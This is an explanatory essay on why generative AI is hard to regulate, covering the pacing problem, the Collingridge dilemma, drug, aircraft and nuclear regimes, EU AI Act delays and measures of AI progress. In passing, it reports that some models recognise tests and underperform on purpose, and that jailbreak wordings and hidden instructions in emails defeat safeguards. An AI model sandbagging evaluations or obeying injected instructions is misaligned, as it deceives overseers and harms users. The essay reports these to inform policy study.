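# Why generative AI is hard to govern: rapid self-improvement, small development teams and near-instant mass deployment

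## The claim that generative AI is unusually hard to govern

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound, video, computer code or actions, usually with a large model trained on a broad range of data. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made it familiar to the public in late 2022. Since then, lawyers, officials and AI researchers have argued that it will be harder to govern than earlier technologies, mainly for three reasons. Generative AI improves quickly and increasingly helps to improve itself. Individuals and small teams can build with it cheaply. A new system or update can reach millions of people at once.

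Much regulation assumes that a product stays fixed after approval, that its makers are few and known, and that it spreads slowly enough for somebody to notice harm in time. If none of these assumptions holds for generative AI, the argument goes, rules that depend on them will fail or come too late. How far the assumptions hold depends partly on how companies make and release these systems.

### How a generative model is made, released and changed

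A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the function, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make later ones slightly better. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The resulting broad model, which researchers call a foundation model, can serve as the base for thousands of different products.

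That breadth already makes generative AI hard to regulate. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts generative systems with predictive ones, which developers build for a single task. If a bank uses a predictive model to forecast loan defaults, an inspector can check how accurate and fair its forecasts are. A language model has no single task to check. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) call it nearly impossible to test such a model on everything it might turn out to be good at.

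They also point to the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but vastly less to run once finished. Far more people can therefore afford to use, or misuse, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) than to train one.

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether among the public or only inside the company that built it. A company that deploys a model publicly can keep the weights on its own servers and give people access through a chatbot, or through an interface to which other companies' software sends requests. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists from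 around the world, rates the developer's power to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for models behind a company's own interface. For open-weight models, it rates that power as almost none, because the developer can neither monitor what people do with the copies nor take them back.

A model's abilities can also change after release. The developer can replace it with a new version overnight. Customers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to improve a particular skill. Developers can connect it to a search engine or a calculator. Users sometimes find abilities that nobody had noticed. Anderljung and colleagues cite the discovery that telling a language model to think step by step made it better at solving problems, without any change to its weights.

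Governance includes statutes and the agencies that enforce them, technical standards, and the rules companies set for themselves. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that the design of a technology also regulates people's conduct, often without any legislator having reviewed it. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI. Most operate inside companies, and few include a way to measure their real-world effects. Some leading developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they choose the threshold themselves, and there is no standard external check.

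### Late laws and missing evidence

People worried about law trailing technology long before ChatGPT. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than its rules. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, blame part of this gap on policymakers' habit of writing a law and then leaving it unchanged for five to ten years, or for good. That approach suits mature industries, where change is slow and fairly predictable, but works poorly for generative AI because expert knowledge in the field can go out of date within months.

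Reuel and Undheim's main example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted AI systems into tiers according to the risk of their use. Foundation models then became widespread. They had no fixed use and so fitted no tier, and the negotiators had to add a clause for them halfway through. The Act won approval in March 2024, with its duties due to start in stages over the following three years. Reuel and Undheim think that if foundation models had arrived after enactment, the law might have been largely ineffective for them. That seems right, but the Act narrowly avoided this, because the legislators noticed the problem and were lucky that they could still change the text.

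A government could in principle reduce the pacing problem by working faster, but a second difficulty would remain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 changing the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the leaded petrol. Today everybody can see the damage, but roads, suburbs and whole industries depend on cars.

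To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of his work, Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it, and they recover some of his other remedies. One was to keep options open, because a society can change course more easily with many small units of production than with a few huge ones. The claim that generative AI is unusually hard to govern counts many small builders as a problem. Both views can be right, because having many builders makes it easier to abandon any one design but harder to find and supervise everyone who is building.

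Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and a developer who could predict nothing could not tell how much to spend on it. Collingridge's remedy therefore needs some of the foresight that his dilemma rules out. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Generative AI in 2026 is probably somewhere in between. Researchers have several years of experience with its failures, but the newest models still surprise their developers.

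The UN panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time it exists it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report*, an earlier expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, had already used the term. It also described the opposite risk, that acting before the evidence is clear leads to measures that do not work. In *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service, Dickinson writes that the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exists. This is a separate problem, because evidence that comes in time to prevent a harm can still describe a model that nobody uses any more.

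The United Nations panel gives reasons to doubt Collingridge's assumption that a technology's consequences become apparent with time. Developers know their own systems far better than anyone else does, and government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share. Models sometimes memorise the answers to published tests. Tests also become less useful for comparing the most capable models as scores approach the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and can then underperform on purpose. Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to assess. The panel nonetheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and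 continuous measurement after release.

### Where the argument comes from

Other technologies have raised these problems too. Collingridge had cars in mind, and scholars were writing about the pacing problem well before generative chatbots existed. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) is one of the best-known statements of the stronger claim that AI is a special case. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection, when the essay appeared.

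They grant that other technologies have had some of the features that make AI hard to govern, but argue that AI is "the first to combine them all". They write that the computing power behind the most advanced models had grown tenfold a year for a decade, and that systems able to improve themselves would probably arrive soon. Software costs almost nothing to copy, share or steal, and three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than a sixtieth of its size. Nearly all AI has both civilian and military uses, and much of it will be able to pursue goals with little human oversight. Any one of these features would strain older models of governance, they write, and "all of them together render these models hopelessly inadequate".

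The essay supports this by contrasting generative AI with other technologies. Cars and aircraft improve in small steps and fail one accident at a time. Nuclear and chemical weapons are expensive to make and hard to hide. Social media spread fast but did not help to create itself. Each comparison is fair, but together they do not show that AI's features make one another worse, which the essay would have to show to justify the word "hopelessly". According to a review from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* names four features that make a technology hard to contain: it has very many uses, evolves very fast, has lopsided effects and acts with growing autonomy. The book is about both AI and synthetic biology, which complicates the claim that AI is unique.

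*The AI power paradox* is more cautious about small developers than people who repeat its argument tend to be. It describes a few large companies as controlling AI outside China, and says they might keep their lead or lose it to many smaller rivals. Bremmer and Suleyman's shorter article for the International Monetary Fund, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), likewise suggests that these rivals may emerge gradually.

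Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published their analysis the same year. They consider only models that could endanger public safety on a large scale, and they find three problems in governing them.

The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, during development or after release. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. Users find wordings that get past its refusals, and attackers hide instructions in emails or documents that the model reads. Often the harm depends entirely on context, because the same copywriting skill can produce a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

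The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread from their first developer to others, through open release, imitation or theft. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples. Within about a week of Meta's announcement of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights online against the company's terms. Roughly three months after ChatGPT appeared, Stanford researchers tried to recreate it for less than $600. An open copy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took two years. Anderljung and colleagues warn that such cases are not necessarily typical. The cases also support the claim about small teams less than they seem to. The Stanford group started from LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train, and the model that overtook GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3's announcement came from DeepMind, a large lab.

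| Feature | *The AI power paradox* | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fast improvement | Central to the case | Secondary; the stress is on surprise |
| Self-improvement | Expected soon | Not one of the three problems |
| Many builders | Possible later; a few firms dominate now | Others copy, imitate or steal what leading firms make |
| Immediate mass reach | Models will be everywhere once released | A background condition that makes misuse harder to stop |
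| Unexpected capabilities | Mentioned as a result of scale | One of the three problems |
| Safeguards that users can defeat | Not singled out | One of the three problems |

The lists agree most closely on how easily capabilities leak, but they differ on speed. Unexpected capabilities would trouble a regulator even if progress were slow, because testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. Proliferation, as *Frontier AI Regulation* uses the term, is about who holds a capability, whereas the claim about near-instant mass deployment is about how many people use a product. A chatbot can gain a hundred million users while a single company keeps control of it.

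Other accounts diverge further. Reuel and Undheim say that generative AI is more accessible to users than earlier AI, but so much more expensive that it prices academics out of research. The UN panel stresses the speed of adoption but also concentration, which is close to the opposite of the small-teams claim. The set of three properties therefore combines worries that these writers share in part, but none of them proposed exactly this set.

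### The argument as premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Much regulation works only if a product stays fixed after approval, its makers are few and known, and it spreads slowly enough for people to notice harm in time.
2. Generative AI does not stay fixed. It improves quickly, partly through its own work, and individual systems go on changing after release.
3. Its makers are not few and known, because individuals and small teams can build with it cheaply.
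4. It does not spread slowly, because a new system or update can reach millions of people at once.
5. So regulation that depends on those three assumptions will fail when governments apply it to generative AI, or will arrive late.

The conclusion covers only regulation that depends on the assumptions. The claim that law must always lag also requires that governments be unable to write other kinds of rules, or to write them soon enough. Bremmer and Suleyman do not believe that, and spend half their essay designing new institutions. Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, compulsory reporting and perhaps licences. The UN panel thinks most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

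The premise about change could be overturned if progress levels off or if AI turns out to speed up AI research very little. Measurements up to mid-2026 suggested otherwise. The United Nations panel found no slowdown and possibly an acceleration, citing a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also cites a report that AI writes 75% of developers' new code, although that figure does not measure a gain in speed. Even with rapid progress, the premise would be much weaker if developers routinely kept fixed versions available, so that people used the same model an inspector had tested.

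The premise about makers looks the weakest if "build" means training a frontier model. According to the same panel, only a handful of organisations have done that. Of the 107 notable models it lists for 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 and institutions in China 35. The premise is stronger if building means adapting an existing model. The panel reports that people can fine-tune even small open-source models to be as persuasive as frontier ones, which puts large-scale influence campaigns within reach of almost anyone. On this second reading, the premise would be false if serious harm came only from frontier models, or if small builders depended on a few suppliers who could cut them off.

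The usual example of fast spread is ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion. The comparison is rough because the user thresholds differ. The panel also separates access to a technology from its adoption, when people and firms work it into what they do, and from its diffusion across an economy. Factories, for example, had electricity decades before it made them clearly more productive. If the harms of generative AI mostly follow diffusion, regulators have more time than you would expect from the user counts. They would also have more time if companies released systems to small groups first and could withdraw them quickly when something went wrong. Regulators don't get this extra time for harms that need only access, such as fraud or a cyberattack.

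The opening premise is a claim about history, and it would be wrong if existing regimes cope well with products that keep changing, come from thousands of makers or sell in the millions within weeks. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* offers some support, attributing the success of command-and-control regulation in the industrial era to the slower pace of innovation and adoption at the time. But this explanation doesn't show whether those regimes also needed products that stayed the same and came from few makers.

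## What earlier regulation assumes about a technology

People who want a licensing agency for AI often point to the agencies that approve medicines and aircraft, and those who want international inspections point to nuclear technology. All three regimes depend, to different degrees, on the product staying fixed, its makers being known and the technology spreading slowly. In each regime, at least one of these assumptions has already failed.

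### Approving a medicine

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its animal results and trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the trials that follow. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug over several months to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3 has 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years and provides most of the safety evidence. At the success rates the FDA gives for each phase, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3.

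The company then applies for approval. Doctors, statisticians and other specialists each review their part of the evidence, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the agency decides within six to ten months of receiving a complete application. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts the median time from application to approval at an estimated 8 months for priority drugs and 12 for the rest.

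Some of that time is a matter of choice. The FDA aims to review selected drugs in one to two months under its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, and it approved several this way between December 2025 and July 2026. But one rejection took four months, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. The vouchers don't shorten the trials, because patients still need time to get better or worse.

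FDA approval of a medicine covers a particular product for a stated use. The company needs the FDA's permission to make a major change, such as to an ingredient. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received 1,667 requests for manufacturing changes that needed advance approval, which it aims to decide within four months, and 1,787 notices of changes that did not. Because the regulator controls how an approved medicine changes, a trial of last year's tablet is still good evidence about this year's.

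The trials also deliberately expand a drug's use slowly, from dozens of people to hundreds and then thousands. Even so, they miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, the chance that no one is injured in a trial of 3,000 people is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. The FDA therefore relies on monitoring after approval, including Phase 4 studies of several thousand patients. Monitoring can fail when a drug becomes popular quickly and its side effect looks like an ordinary illness. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Tens of millions of people took it before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

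The assumption about makers has failed too. Medicine has always had many makers, and the FDA needs to know who they are. American pharmacies may mix medicines to order without FDA approval, an exemption meant for individual patients. In 2012 a Massachusetts pharmacy shipped contaminated steroid injections across the country. More than 750 people fell ill and more than 60 died. A year later, Congress responded by creating a category of large mixing pharmacies, which can register with the FDA and accept its inspections.

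### Certifying an aircraft

An aircraft maker needs approval for the design, for its production system and for each finished aircraft. The regulator reviews the design and oversees ground and flight tests. The seven-phase process in *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ends with a type certificate, which covers the design, and a production certificate, which allows the company to build copies. The FAA says a new type takes five to nine years to certify and an amended version of an existing type takes three to five. In Europe, the period for a large aircraft is five years, which the regulator can extend, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Aircraft certification*.

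The type certificate covers a design, so it is useful only if the aircraft that people fly in match that design. Amending a certificate also relies on the old design being a good guide to the new one. Boeing applied for an amended certificate for its 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

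In April 2020 the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page still described the Boeing 737 MAX as having "minor changes" from the previous 737, but by July 2025 the agency had changed "minor" to "major". The FAA had already spent about five years reviewing the aircraft before certifying it, and its test pilots had flown with the MCAS flight-control software, so a longer review might not have helped unless the agency also knew what had changed.

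The Boeing 737 MAX's slow spread limited the damage. Fewer than 400 were in service in March 2019, all with known owners. Regulators around the world grounded them within days of the second crash, but more than four months after the first.

The FAA also depends on knowing the manufacturers well. Its certification service has more than 1,300 staff, and it delegates some checks to approved people inside the companies. It couldn't do this without knowing which companies to supervise. Small drones tested this assumption in the 2010s, when hundreds of thousands of Americans bought them. In December 2015, the FAA began registering drone owners instead of certifying each model like an airliner, and it later wrote rules on where and how owners could fly their drones.

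### Controlling nuclear technology

A national agency licenses each civil nuclear power reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first entered commercial service in July 2023. A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the operator needs permission for any change that significantly affects safety. Such long licences have suited the technology, which Reuel and Undheim describe as stable until the recent arrival of small modular reactors.

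Weapons need a second layer of control, between countries. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the agency. Inspectors measure what is physically there, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. They then calculate:

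material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

A small difference between the amounts of nuclear material recorded and measured may be measurement error, while a large one may mean that somebody has diverted material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is almost ready to use, within three months if it is still inside spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These deadlines are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon, so monthly inspections would achieve little if that took only a day.

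The accounts cover only what governments declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. In the early 2000s, investigators exposed a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Material accounts alone could not have revealed the sale of designs, because copying a design removes nothing from a stockpile. The buyers still needed factories, uranium and years of work, which gave inspectors and intelligence agencies other chances to catch them.

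### Technologies led by companies and by governments

Companies develop medicines and airliners to sell, and a state can license these products because it controls its own market. Governments developed nuclear weapons, and since no national licensing agency can restrain a foreign government, states rely on treaties to control those weapons.

Generative AI comes mostly from companies. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, contrasts it with the internet, which governments helped to fund and shape. Neuillé argues that the near-total privatisation of AI has left public institutions with too little understanding to write good rules. Generative models are also hard to license in the way medicines are, because the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective for its intended use, and a generative model has too many uses for that. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative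 AI in Regulation* argues that regulators who try to cover all of these uses end up relying on technical features, such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it, which makes their rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A national licence also does little to control an open-weight model that people can download from abroad.

A treaty is attractive because the technology has military value and moves easily across borders, but treaties bind governments, and companies hold the leading models. A government can pass its obligations on to companies under its authority, as it does with reactor operators, but inspectors would still need something to count. Nuclear accounting works because uranium taken from a site is missing from that site's inventory. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Proposals for international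 control often focus on advanced chips because they are easier to count, though a count does not show what the owners are doing with them.

Licensing and international agreement seem able to work together, judging by aviation. EASA certifies European aircraft designs while foreign authorities, including the FAA, validate them in parallel, and EASA validates American designs in the same way under bilateral agreements. Governments could build something similar for AI, but they would first have to agree on what they were certifying, which is much easier for an aircraft than for an AI model.

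### How long it takes to make a law

None of these regimes can operate without legislation. The European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious law so far, began as a proposal in April 2021. Legislators later added general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, to the proposal. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties started later, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of them. The current dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

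| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August; otherwise unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
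| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Their providers will have had more than six and a half years between the first proposal and the start of their duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also records a one-year postponement for AI inside products such as medical devices, whose providers will have had more than seven years. Duties for general-purpose models began sooner, but still two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and nobody could enforce them for another year.

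The technology's speed explains only part of what looks like a clear case of the pacing problem. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier burden on companies partly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing whether products comply. Better-organised institutions could have avoided much of this delay, however fast AI was developing.

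The amendment was adopted fairly quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the stand-alone high-risk duties would have begun. Legislators also used the amendment to ban sexual deepfakes and abuse material. They justified the ban by pointing to developments since the original Act, including the widespread use of systems that produce such images.

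The ban covers systems intended for that purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material if their providers lack reasonable safeguards. The European Union judges those safeguards partly against the state of the art, so the standard can rise without another amendment as the technology improves. Legislators can evidently write a rule that doesn't depend on a fixed product, though somebody still has to decide what counts as state of the art.

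On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technologies that generate or alter text, images, sound and video. The rules required providers to label synthetic content. Neuillé considers them a striking case of rapid obsolescence, because the chatbot boom raised issues they did not cover and even their terminology fell out of use. China then introduced measures specifically for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

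Calling the deep synthesis rules "obsolete" seems too strong, because the 2023 measures did not repeal them and refer back to them on labelling. The earlier rules missed a great deal, but regulators filled some of the gaps within nine months of ChatGPT's release. China's government can issue binding rules with less negotiation than the EU needs, but that speed has drawbacks, including less opportunity for outsiders to challenge a bad rule.

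In the United States, Congress usually passes a statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The agency drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, revises it and issues the final version. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), studied 16 rules closely and found that the process took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The GAO's averages for individual agencies included about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency and seven at the FDA (cited in Towns, 2009).

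The GAO's figure is old and its sample was small. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* looks at a larger set of rules and gives a median of only 13 months. Part of the difference arises because a few very slow rules pull up an average but barely move a median. The Cato figure also includes some rules that agencies issued almost instantly. At the other extreme, four rules from the workplace safety regulator took an average of ten years from proposal to completion. The Cato Institute concludes that long delays are a problem at certain agencies, not across the whole government. How long an AI rule took would therefore depend heavily on which agency was responsible and how hard the industry fought it.

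### Ordinary software broke the assumptions first

Long before generative AI, software companies were updating products after sale over the internet, for millions of customers at a time. Anyone with a computer could write a program, and governments never required most programs to pass inspection before release. In May 2000, a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread around the world in a day and infected millions of machines. Investigators traced it to a college student in Manila, but prosecutors had to drop the charges because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. The country passed one within six weeks of the outbreak, but it did not apply to acts committed before it passed.

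A company can also exploit fast spread. The ride-hailing company Uber expanded into cities where the law was unclear or hostile, then enlisted its customers to lobby for changing it. Margan calls this strategy "too big to ban" in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*. Uber depended on an app that people could download in minutes, but the app had a known owner, and some cities restricted or banned Uber's services.

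Governments responded to software mainly by regulating how people used it. They made hacking a crime, imposed duties on companies that hold personal data, and inspected code closely where it controlled something dangerous, such as an aircraft. Many of those laws also apply to generative AI. They worked tolerably well for programs that mostly did only what a programmer had written them to do. They are less well suited to a general model whose own developers can't list its abilities, and they date from a time when people wrote nearly all of each new version of a program themselves.

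## Three kinds of self-improvement and how fast each is happening

People who call generative AI self-improving may mean that each new model is better than the last, that a system keeps changing after its release, or that AI does some of the research that produces better AI. Regulators could put each new model through a new approval, as they do with new types of aircraft. Changes after release weaken a system's existing approval. AI that does AI research can bring the next model sooner, perhaps before anyone has finished writing a rule about the current one.

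### Models, systems and research

When a company releases a better model, it has trained a new set of weights using more data, more computing power or better methods, and the old model stays the same. This is hardly self-improvement, because people plan and pay for all of it.

After release, an AI system can change in the model itself or in the instructions, tools, filters and stored information around it. Much of this change does not alter the model's weights. A new version released under the same product name does, so a customer who thinks of the chatbot as one product may have used several models.

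AI agents do a small part of AI research when they fix bugs in researchers' programs, and would do far more if they chose their own research questions and trained their own successors. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A lab can use AI heavily without such a loop. For example, if agents save researchers the same share of their time every year, research moves faster than it would without them but does not keep speeding up.

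The meanings of "self-improvement" are easy to confuse, as with a chatbot that remembers its user. If someone mentions a nut allergy, the application saves a short note and gives it to the model with that user's questions in later conversations. This changes the chatbot after release, but on a very small scale. The user gets different answers, while the model's weights stay the same and other users are unaffected.

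A released model does not ordinarily keep learning from the people it talks to, though features like this encourage the common belief that it does. The provider fixes the weights before release, and everyone uses the same weights until the provider replaces them. The model can use what someone said earlier in a conversation because the software feeds it the earlier messages again. Depending on its policy and the user's settings, a provider may also keep conversations and train a new version on them. Companies have reason to be careful about letting a model learn from users. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up phrases from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

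A system can nonetheless get better with practice while its weights stay the same. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models played a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially from game to game. Outside testers can't change the weights of a closed model, so the improvement presumably came from information the models carried between games. Such a system could behave quite differently after months of work for one employer than it did when an inspector tested it for an afternoon.

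New tools and settings have a similar effect. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, by improving the system around the model rather than the model itself. It changed two settings in the interface that software uses to call the model, so that the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long.

Agents that write training code are a harder case. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed, and by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. An agent that does this for a real training run is doing AI research, but the benefit goes to a successor with different weights, while the agent stays the same. If it retrained its own weights and then took over its own live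 service, all three kinds of self-improvement would happen at once. Many people probably picture this when they hear "self-improvement", but the companies describe a more modest process that people direct.

Nobody seems to have measured a general rate for post-release change, and a single figure would mean little because a provider can change a system's instructions several times in a day or leave them unchanged for months. Researchers have much better measurements of how much successive models improve and, since autumn 2026, of AI's part in research.

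### How fast new models are improving

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistics resemble those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and another unit to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The units therefore depend on the formula, much as IQ points do, and ten points near the top of the index may not bring the same practical gain as ten near the bottom.

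OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 127 on the index, and its o3, released in April 2025, scores 149. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by October 2026 but was still slightly behind the leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

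Progress had already sped up once by then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted later ones. It found a speed-up in three of four measures: the index, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and a composite of mathematics tests. It did not find one in the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast.

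The puzzles showed no acceleration. Models got only five attempts at each and had no outside tools, a set-up that developers had not focused on in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of puzzle scores from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because the other three measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, letting a model try many times and rewarding the attempts that work. Computers can't check negotiation or management in the same way, and progress there may have been slower.

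Pretraining loss measures progress without a benchmark. In pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

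In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They work at METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nobody knows how a given drop in loss translates into useful ability, so the models are not necessarily becoming useful seven times as fast.

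A more mundane possible explanation for the change is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. This fits with OpenAI president Greg Brockman's description of a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the earlier trend line was unusually flat and the later one includes gains from a backlog of human work. A few more quarters of data should help test this, because those gains would end once the backlog ran out.

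Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but are 22 points apart on the capabilities index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about loss and publishes the loss curve of Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. That curve also falls over time. Together, the index and the loss figures make it hard to believe that progress had levelled off by late 2026, but neither measures how much of the work AI did.

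### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find out. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

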